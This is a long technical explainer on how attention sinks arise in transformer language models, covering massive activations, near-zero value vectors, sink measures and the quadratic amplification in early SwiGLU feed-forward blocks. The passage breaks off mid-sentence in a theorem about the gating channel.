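# How massive activations and near-zero value vectors produce attention sinks in language models

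## What an attention sink is and why attention weights alone mislead

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from many later tokens in a language model, regardless of its meaning. In most current models, the sink is the first token of the input, often a marker that represents no text. A few numbers in the sink's internal vector tend to be hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical (massive activations), and its value vector, which attention copies to later tokens, tends to be close to zero. Sinks and massive activations make some practical tasks harder, such as storing a model in low-precision numbers or running it on very long texts. They also make attention maps harder to interpret. These maps show which tokens attend to which, and people often use them to explain what a model is doing.

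### The parts of a transformer

A language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, fragments of words, punctuation, and a few special markers that open or separate texts. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, and they closely resemble each other. Meta's Llama models have served as a template for many others, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes their design in detail.

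In Llama 2 7B, each token starts as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the vector with weight matrices, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running sum for each token is called the residual stream. If an early block adds a very large number at some coordinate, the number stays there until a later block adds its opposite.

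Blocks do not read the residual stream as it stands. In the usual pre-norm arrangement each block first rescales its input, and the usual rescaling is RMSNorm. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of $h$. (A learned factor for each coordinate follows, which the next weight matrix can absorb.) With 4,096 coordinates every vector enters the block at length 64, whether its length in the residual stream was 10 or 10,000. Only the direction gets through.

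After the last layer, the model turns each token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The standard score for these predictions is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens, so lower is better.

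### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each head multiplies every token's normalized vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token $i$ should take from token $j$, the head computes the dot product of the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ and divides it by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$. A causal mask removes all tokens that come after $i$, since a model that could look ahead would have nothing to predict. The softmax function then converts the remaining scores, or logits, into weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

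$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

(Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which the formula leaves out.)

The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a head must distribute a full unit of weight even when no earlier token is useful. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. If 100 tokens have the same score and one other token's score is higher by 6.8, a difference called the logit gap, that token takes 90% of the weight. Under the causal mask, every later token can attend to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is exactly one in every head.

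Before a head's output joins the residual stream, it passes through one more matrix, the head's share $W_O$ of the block's output projection. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the result still splits into one term per token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote it this way:

$$\text{head output for token } i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W_O$$

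Token $j$ contributes the vector $a_{ij} f(x_j)$. The size of this contribution is $a_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, so it depends on both the attention weight and the length of $f(x_j)$. Someone who looks only at the weights assumes, usually without noticing, that the vectors $f(x_j)$ are all about equally long.

Suppose a sink token receives an attention weight of 0.9 and its transformed value is one tenth as long as those of the other tokens, which have length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.1, so together they can contribute up to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a limit they reach only if their vectors all point the same way. The sink may therefore add less than the other tokens combined, even though it has nine times their total weight. The head's whole output has a length of at most 0.19, while a head that spread its attention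 over ordinary tokens could reach 1. The head moves very little information from any token, but its attention map shows one dark column at the first token, which a reader could easily take to mean that the head carries something important from there to every other position.

Vector length is also a limited measure, because it shows how much a head writes but not how later blocks use it. A short vector added in the same direction at every position could still matter as a constant offset.

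### From BERT's separator to the named sink

Researchers observed attention sinks before the term existed. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, without a causal mask. BERT's inputs contain a separator token after each passage. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through the model's 144 heads and found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention had been spread evenly, the separators would have received about 1/64 of it.

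When heads processed the separator, more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other separator. This suggests that the separator doesn't gather a summary of the passage for other heads to read, since heads would then attend broadly to the text when processing it. In one head of layer 8, direct objects attended to their verbs, and words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator. From such behaviour, Clark and colleagues guessed that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", a default for when the head's function does not apply. To check this, they computed how strongly BERT's prediction loss responds to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the loss responds very little to changes in that attention. In the same year, Vig and Belinkov described a similar pattern as "null attention", as noted in *Why do LLMs attend to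 the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

The gradient test showed that the weight on the separator hardly mattered, but not why. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vector length $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ on 992 Wikipedia sequences in the same model. For separators, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so separators that got more attention tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was weaker for commas and periods (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary tokens (−0.06). When they multiplied weight by length, the special tokens no longer appeared to dominate. The short vectors also explain the small gradients, because the effect of changing a weight $a_{ij}$ is proportional to the vector it multiplies.

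Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT also discounts common words through their value vectors, an effect that attention weights alone don't show. The rarer a word, the longer its transformed vector (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), whereas frequency had almost no relation to attention weight. However, *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on the model, cites evidence that most of the heads that contribute most remain hard to interpret even after accounting for vector length.

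The term "attention sink" comes from an engineering problem. A chatbot that runs for days cannot keep the keys and values of every past token in memory. One remedy is to keep only the most recent ones, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this can ruin a model's predictions as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity was 5.60 when line breaks replaced those first four tokens, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their meaning hardly mattered.

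Their explanation starts from the constraint that attention weights sum to one. A head with no strong match for its query must still place its weight somewhere, and the earliest tokens are the easiest to train as sinks because every later token can see them. Removing them takes a large term out of the softmax denominator. In the worked example above, deleting the sink would raise the total weight on the remaining tokens from 0.1 to 1, so a head that had written very little would write ten times as much of their values. The damage varied widely between models. Without the initial tokens, Falcon 7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90, while Llama 2 7B's rose from 9.59 to 3,360. Keeping one initial token was enough to restore Falcon, but Llama 2 7B needed about four.

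### The three signatures in one model

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) shows the sink's three peculiarities together in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers. The input is the marker that opens every text, followed by two short sentences, "Summer is warm." and "Winter is cold." In layer 24 (counting from 0), several heads place much of their attention weight on the marker. Averaged across all layers and heads, the marker's value vectors are much shorter than those of the other tokens. Its vector in the residual stream is much longer than theirs in every layer except the first and last. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already traced such extra length to a few individual numbers in the vector.

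| Signature | What is unusual about the sink token | Name in Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy attention | Many later tokens give it most of their weight | Attention sink |
| Near-zero value | The vector that heads copy from it is short | Value-state drain |
| Large residual norm | Its vector in the residual stream is very long | Residual-state peak |

Guo and colleagues include the output matrix in their definition of the value, so their short vectors are the $f(x)$ of the formula above and directly affect what a head writes. However, the plot pools all heads, so it does not show that the heads with the strongest sinks have the smallest values. The longest vector in the stream can yield the shortest values because RMSNorm removes its length before the value matrix acts, and the size of the result then depends on how that matrix treats the vector's direction.

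Whether to include a small contribution in the definition of a sink is a choice. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hold that the essential property is the mismatch between the attention a token receives and its contribution, so high attention alone is not enough. Their definition captures what makes sinks strange, but a definition by attention alone is more useful for studying causes because it lets experiments test whether a sink can exist with an ordinary value vector or without massive activations.

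### Measuring a sink

The two common measures define a sink by its attention weights, without using value vectors, and are usually computed only for the first token.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed the sink ratio. For each head, they average the weight that the first token receives from all $T$ tokens of a sequence:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}$$

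A head counts as having a sink if $\alpha_1$ exceeds a threshold, normally 0.3, and the sink ratio is the share of such heads in the whole model. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no principle singles out 0.3. They chose it because it is strict but not too sensitive to sequence length, and they fix that length, typically at 64 tokens, when they compare models. A head that spread its attention evenly would have an $\alpha_1$ of about 0.07 at 64 tokens, because early tokens have so few others to attend to, and 0.002 at 4,096 tokens.

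Gu and colleagues' results for three kinds of input show how little the content of a text has to do with sinks:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The ratio in the last column drops to zero because the first token is no longer special, although the model still has the mechanism that produces sinks. When the input is one token repeated, every position in the Mistral and Llama models ends up with the same vector in the residual stream. All of the positions have massive activations, and they share the attention that the first token would otherwise collect. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, which keeps the copies distinct.

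The other measure is the mean attention to the first token over all heads and layers, without a threshold. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, report 46.7% for a standard model with 15 billion parameters. This average hides large differences between layers. In layer 21 of their baseline, the figure is 83%.

The sink ratio and the mean attention to the first token are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. A head counts the same toward the sink ratio whether it gives the first token 0.31 or 0.95 of its weight, so a ratio of 99% at a threshold of 0.3 is compatible with any mean from about 30% to 99%. At the same threshold, a mean of 46.7% is compatible with any sink ratio from 24% upward. Barbero and colleagues report figures for Llama 3.1 405B that happen to coincide, with almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt going to the opening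 marker and 80% of the heads forming strong sinks.

Papers can use the name "sink ratio" for different calculations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues keep the threshold of 0.3 and the 64 tokens but count a head if any position in the first half of the sequence passes. On the same model and text, their figure is always at least as high as the first-token version. They also divide by the full sequence length for every position. A token at position 32, visible to 33 of the 64 tokens, can therefore score at most 0.52, and later positions are less likely to reach the threshold. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the 0.3 threshold to Mamba, an architecture without softmax attention, using an attention matrix reconstructed from the model's internal channels, so its percentages are not comparable with those from Llama.

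A measure tied to the first token can also miss a sink. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, the first token received the most attention in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Language models have sinks at the first token far more consistently, but some also have them at a period or line break later in the text, which a first-token score leaves out.

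## Which tokens get massive activations, and where in the network

A massive activation is a single number in the residual stream, at one token and in one channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues call a number massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same layer. They describe this definition as loose, but it applies to the same kind of number in many different models.

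In Llama 2 7B, the largest recorded activation was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The next three were 1,547, 802 and 477. For a short sentence, each layer's residual stream holds about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. All four lie in two spike channels, 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096 channels. The spike channels and the sizes of the massive activations differ between models. The largest activation was 1,264 in Llama 2 13B and 7,100 in Mixtral 8x7B, and some in Llama 2 70B exceed 15,000.

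The sizes of these activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141), and the second largest averaged −1,507 (standard deviation 83). In Llama 2 13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the mean.

Engineers who compress models into low-precision numbers already knew about outlier features, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022 and which look similar to massive activations. An outlier feature is a channel with large values for many tokens, while a massive activation occurs at only one or a few tokens. A channel can also qualify as an outlier feature with values just above 6, far below the cutoff for a massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none was a spike channel.

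### Rise, plateau and cancellation

Massive activations are absent at the start of the network and usually gone by the end. In Llama 2 7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly the same size until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured what each block adds to the residual stream and found that one or two early feed-forward blocks, called step-up blocks, add the large values. Later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, so the sum barely changes. Near the end, one or more step-down blocks add values about as large as those from the step-up blocks but with the opposite sign, which returns the sum to the normal range.

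Their results for six models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen family, are as follows (layers count from 1):

| Model | Layers | Written in layer | Cancelled in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In all six models, feed-forward blocks write the massive activations. In four of them, attention blocks do some or all of the cancelling. Massive activations also rise early in much larger models. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) located the rise in layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B.

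Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the same definition to a wider range of models and found some that don't follow this pattern. In Falcon 2 11B, the massive activations grow in several steps through the middle layers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 models, they keep growing with depth. Owen and colleagues suspect this is because these Gemma models normalize the output of each block as well as its input. Some activations in Gemma 3 pass 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit format, so the researchers had to run these models at higher precision. They found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B.

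### Which tokens spike

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups by the tokens that carry massive activations:

| Tokens | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first period or line break | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters such as periods and commas, and some words such as "and", "of" and "from" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

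In Mixtral, even with inputs of 4,096 tokens, most of the affected tokens come early in the sequence.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use these tokens to store constants. The first token suits this purpose because every later token can attend to it, and a delimiter suits it because it has little meaning to lose. Massive activations might appear only after a few layers because the model first needs to pass the token's own meaning on to other positions. They did not test these explanations directly. However, Owen and colleagues found massive activations on more meaningful words, such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", in Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models.

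Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in the input, regardless of its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of the input and checked whether it developed them. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens did. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the share ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random initial values. Tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so elsewhere.

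### What the first token's isolation does

Since the first token's attention weight on itself is always one, its query and key drop out of the calculation. If $x_1$ is the token's normalized vector, the whole attention block reduces to

$$\text{output for the first token} = \sum_{h} x_1 W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} = x_1 W_{VO}$$

where the sum runs over the heads. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that it consistently turns the first token's vector toward the direction that the step-up block amplifies. The output for any other token also depends on the text before it, which usually keeps it away from that direction.

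The formula also implies that rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use, cannot cause the first token's massive activations. RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so it cannot affect the first token's residual vector. It could still affect how closely later tokens' queries match the first token's key.

Two groups tested whether isolation is enough by imposing it on another token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, blocked the token at index 10 in Llama 2 7B from attending to anything before it, and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. The isolated token became a sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in five models. In a separate test they gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. They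 ran both tests on 64-token passages from Wikipedia without the opening marker, and their sink ratio averages attention only over the tokens that can see the position in question:

| Model | First token, normal | First token, key rotation changed | 16th token, normal | 16th token, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
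| Qwen2 7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing the rotation made little difference in the four models that already had a strong sink. Isolating the 16th token gave it both a sink and massive activations, though only weakly in Mistral. When Kiya and colleagues isolated the token only in layers 1 to 3, the sink ratio reached at least 90% of the value it reached when they isolated the token in every layer. Isolating it only in the middle or late layers had almost no effect. This timing also fits the early rise. The rotation test supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, because it changes only the first token's key, not the queries.

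### Attending to itself, or receiving only one value

Unlike its neighbours, an isolated token attends only to itself and receives a single value vector instead of a mixture. Kiya and colleagues separated these two properties with inputs that repeat one token 64 times. All positions in such an input share one value vector, so any weighted average of their values is that same vector. As in the repeated-token test by Gu and colleagues, massive activations appeared at every position, even though attention was spread over the whole input. This points to the unmixed value as the cause.

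They then put one different token into the run of identical tokens. When it came third, the two tokens before it developed massive activations, but later positions, which could now mix two different values, did not. When it came first, only that token developed massive activations. Putting the different token in any of the first three positions raised the sink ratio at the first token from zero to 68–80% in Llama 2 7B and 42–55% in Qwen2 7B.

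The result is less general than the isolation experiment. Mistral reached at most 16%, and Pythia less than 1%, although isolation had worked well in Pythia. The result also doesn't show how much mixing is needed to prevent a spike. Kiya and colleagues define a value as either mixed or unmixed, with no degrees in between. But in a run of 64 tokens that are identical except for one earlier token, the last token would still take 63/64 of its mixture from copies of its own value if attention were even.

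### What the feed-forward blocks could detect

The first token's unmixed value must affect its representation in a way that the next feed-forward blocks can detect. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this in Llama 3.1 8B after removing the opening marker, and found that the model separates the first token from the others and gives it a long vector within two layers. The paper calls this mechanism the P0-Sink Circuit (P0 stands for position zero).

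In the first layer, the attention block averages values for every token except the first. By this point, the first token's vector already leans toward a direction shared by first tokens in different texts, though its length has not yet risen sharply. The feed-forward blocks then amplify the difference between this vector and those of the other tokens. After the second layer, the vectors of first tokens from different texts point in almost the same direction.

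Peng and colleagues use a simple model to show what averaging does. They assume that every value vector has length 1 and makes the same angle with a shared direction $u$:

$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, s_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle, and $s_i$ is a random direction perpendicular to $u$, different for each token. If the attention weights are $p_i$, the output $c$ has an expected squared length of

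$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token attends only to itself, so its output has length 1. When a later token attends evenly to 64 tokens and $\alpha = 0.7$, its output has length $\sqrt{0.49 + 0.51/64}$, or about 0.71, because averaging preserves the part the values share and cancels most of the rest.

The measured length of the attention output falls with position. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it is 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second and 0.59 for the token at index 64. However, the first two tokens are hard to tell apart by length, particularly in Llama 3.2 1B, where the values are 1.04 and 1.03. Peng and colleagues regard the difference in length as the signal that the feed-forward blocks detect, but an experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that length alone is not enough.

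Li and colleagues changed the attention output $o$ of one token in Llama 2 7B in two ways. Multiplying the whole vector by a factor $\lambda$ did not create a sink. Enlarging only its difference from the average value vector $\mu$ did:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

The second change also turns the vector away from the average direction. In terms of Peng and colleagues' model, it enlarges $s_i$, the part that averaging would have cancelled, and leaves the shared part roughly unchanged.

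Li and colleagues measured the variance of each coordinate of the attention output across random inputs, and found it was far higher at the first position than at later ones. They used random tokens because the variance at the first position would be zero if every input began with the same marker. Variance is a property of a set of inputs, but a feed-forward block processes one vector at a time, so a vector's distance from the average is closer to something the block could respond to.

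All these studies trace the first token's spike to the lack of mixing in early attention, followed by amplification in a feed-forward block. This doesn't explain why nearly every vocabulary item, when it comes first, ends up with large values in the same channels, since the parts that averaging cancels differ from token to token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this shared direction to the learned matrix $W_{VO}$. That is plausible, but neither greater length nor greater variance explains why training should produce such a matrix.

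### When the opening marker matters more

Many models' inputs always begin with the same marker, so the marker's identity could matter as well as its position. In the Llama models that Peng and colleagues tested, removing the marker weakened sinks only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the sink ratio in Llama 3.1 8B was 95.4% with or without it. But in Mistral 7B v0.3, removing it cut the ratio over all layers from 87.5% to 1.9%.

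Kiya and colleagues swapped the marker with the 16th token. In Llama 2 7B, both positions then had strong sinks, with ratios of 92% at the first position and 76% at the 16th (a head can count toward both). In Mistral, the sink mostly followed the marker, with ratios of 17% at the first position and 64% at the 16th. In a short example from Oh and colleagues, the location of Mistral 7B's massive activations also depended on the marker. Without it, they appeared at the first period and not at the first token, which does not fit the grouping by Sun, Chen and colleagues. With the marker at the start, they appeared at the marker instead of the period.

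Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens. Later tokens in a long text therefore can't attend to the first token, so the model would be less likely to learn a sink based on position alone. This explanation is incomplete because the window also excludes an opening marker, and they leave a closer investigation to later work. Some Gemma models also need the marker. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on a short test sentence only when the marker was present.

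A fixed token can also become the sink during training if it comes early enough in the input. In an experiment in *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed mask token near the start of the training inputs, such as at position 2, drew attention away from the first token. When the mask token came more than about 16 tokens in, the first token was still the sink.

GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, is a clearer exception. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel studied its 124-million-parameter version in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026). The first token normally received 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of the input, averaged over layers 4 to 11. Setting its word embedding to zero left this share at 56.1%. Replacing its position vector with the second position's cut the share to 1.7%, even though the token still attended only to itself. The first feed-forward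 block turns the first position's vector into massive activations. Attending only to itself is therefore not enough to make a token a sink in every model, and the claim that positional encoding does not create the sink holds only for models with rotary encoding.

### Why delimiters spike

The mask lets a period in the middle of a text attend to everything before it, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that delimiters still become nearly isolated in the early layers. Delimiter embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the vector of RMSNorm's learned per-coordinate scaling factors, so their normalized vectors are unusually large. In several heads, each delimiter then attends mostly to itself. Its output becomes close to that of an isolated token, and the same feed-forward block amplifies it.

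This would explain why a period can spike in almost any sentence, but not why only the first period or line break does so in Llama 2 7B, since later periods start with the same embedding. The spikes on words such as "polished" also need a separate explanation, unless those words' embeddings align with the normalization factors. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether unmixed values account for the sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text.

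## How an early feed-forward block produces massive activations

After the first attention blocks, the first token's vector is partly aligned with a particular direction but is not yet unusually long. The step-up block turns this partial alignment into massive activations. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector has an average length of 3.49 just before the feed-forward block of layer 2 and 932 just after it. A feed-forward block processes each token separately, so the jump depends only on the block's fixed weights and the direction of the vector that enters it.

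### Inside a SwiGLU block

Most current models use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU, which has three weight matrices: gate, up and down. In Llama 2 7B, the normalized input $x$ has 4,096 coordinates. The gate and up matrices each turn it into 11,008 numbers, one for each intermediate unit. If $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the rows of the two matrices that belong to unit $j$, the unit's value is

$$z_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

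The down matrix then converts the 11,008 values back into 4,096 coordinates. Its column $w_j$ belongs to unit $j$, and the block's output is

$$y = \sum_j z_j\, w_j$$

Each unit therefore adds one fixed vector, its column, to the residual stream, and $z_j$ sets how much of it.

SiLU passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. For example, it turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03. When the gate number $g_j \cdot x$ is large and positive, $z_j$ is therefore close to the product of two numbers that both depend on $x$, so doubling both roughly quadruples $z_j$.

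Oh and colleagues fed the opening marker to Llama 3 8B and followed it through the early layers. The first massive activations appeared among the intermediate values of layer 2's feed-forward block, before the down matrix. The large values in the residual stream came after them.

### The quadratic amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived a simple formula for the spike from Llama 2 7B. They ran 1,024 sentences through the model and found that, for spike tokens in the step-up block, SiLU barely changed the direction or length of the vector of gate numbers. If $\mathrm{SiLU}(t)$ is replaced by $t$, the output in channel $k$ becomes

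$$y_k \approx \sum_j w_{kj}\,(g_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot x) = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j u_j^\top$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the entry of column $w_j$ in channel $k$. Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, which is $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_r$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, so the output is a weighted sum of squared projections:

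$$y_k \approx \sum_r \lambda_r\,(s_r \cdot x)^2$$

In spike channels, one eigenvalue is far larger than all the others, and its eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same in every spike channel. Other channels have no such eigenvalue. For a spike channel, the sum reduces to one term. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so $s \cdot x = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. Squaring this gives

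$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

(The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda_k\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which leaves out the squares.)

With a width of 4,096 and an eigenvalue of 1, an input with a cosine of 0.5 to the shared direction produces an output of 4,096 × 0.5² = 1,024. Reducing the cosine tenfold, to 0.05, reduces the output a hundredfold, to 4,096 × 0.05², or about 10. A random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096, so it produces an output of about 1 on average.

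A cosine near 0.5 is realistic. In Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues found that the first token's vector had an average length of 3.49 and a component of about 1.5 along the trigger direction they identified, which gives a cosine of roughly 0.4. When they put the same tokens in second position, the component was much smaller for most of them.

According to the formula, massive activations occur in few channels because only a few have a matrix $S_k$ with a very large eigenvalue. In Llama 2 7B, such matrices occur only in the step-up and step-down blocks. Since the spike channels share an eigenvector, an input that triggers one triggers them all. The ratio between the activations of two spike channels is $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ for any such input, because the squared projection onto the shared eigenvector cancels.

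The four massive activations in Llama 2 7B, at two tokens and in two channels, fit this prediction because the ratios 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7. A vector with only the two smaller values, 802 and 477, would have a length of 933, almost exactly the average that Wang and colleagues measured for first tokens. The smaller pair therefore probably belongs to the first token and the larger pair to the period.

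### How one unit can produce the whole pattern

The shared eigenvector has a simple source in the weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the down matrix has unusually large entries in the spike channels for certain units, and that the gate and up rows of those units are nearly parallel. Suppose that one such unit produces the spike, with $g_j = a s$ and $u_j = b s$. It then adds

$$w_{kj}\,a b\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

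to channel $k$. The eigenvector is the common direction of the two rows, and the eigenvalue is $w_{kj}ab$. The ratios between spike channels are therefore just the ratios between entries in one column of the down matrix. If the two rows were perpendicular, the unit would instead contribute two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, and no single direction would control the output.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found the trigger direction using a linear approximation of the block. They replaced the nonlinear part with a matrix fitted by least squares, which reduced the whole block to a single matrix. This matrix cannot reproduce the squared growth, but its singular vectors gave them a complete set of perpendicular input directions to test. When they fed these into the real block, only the leading one produced a very long output. Removing the component along this direction just before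 the block eliminated the long vectors, but it also reduced the quality of the generated text.

They also removed every attention block from Llama 2 7B and fed in each token of the vocabulary alone. The five tokens with the longest vectors after layer 2 included the period, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the opening marker. Feed-forward blocks alone can apparently move the embeddings of these tokens to the trigger direction. This weakens the argument by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that delimiters reach that direction by attending mostly to themselves, at least if that step is supposed to be necessary.

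### When the gate is not close to the identity

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used six models to test the assumption that SiLU acts as the identity. They compared the vector of gate numbers before and after SiLU for the first tokens of random sequences. If the assumption held exactly, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. Only Llama 2 7B came close, with 0.97 and 0.81. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.16.

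However, this comparison covers all the intermediate units, while the spike depends on only a few. SiLU could suppress most of the gate numbers and still pass the few that matter almost unchanged. If it kept some numbers intact and set the rest to zero, the cosine and the length ratio would be equal, and in Mistral's Ministral 3 3B both are 0.79. The quadratic form therefore describes the whole block poorly in most models, but it could still hold for the units that produce the spike.

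The approximation also fails when the input's sign is flipped. A purely quadratic block would produce the same output for $x$ and $-x$, but in a real SwiGLU block, flipping the sign closes the units that were open. Mao and colleagues account for this asymmetry.

### The gating channel

Mao and colleagues looked for the trigger in individual input coordinates. They fed five sequences of five random tokens each, without an opening marker, into Llama 3.2 1B, whose vectors have 2,048 coordinates. In the sequence they describe in detail, the first token's normalized vector had a value of 8.807 in coordinate 894 when it entered the step-up block, and all its other values were below 2 in absolute value. The other four tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in coordinate 894. Because the output grows with the square of this value, the first token would produce a spike more than 70 times larger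 than any of the others would.

They call this coordinate the massive activation gating channel. It is in the feed-forward block's input, whereas the spike channels are in the block's output.

Their theorem describes what any SwiGLU block does when one input channel $i$ becomes very large. Let the value in that channel be $t$ and keep the others fixed. As $t$ grows toward positive infinity,

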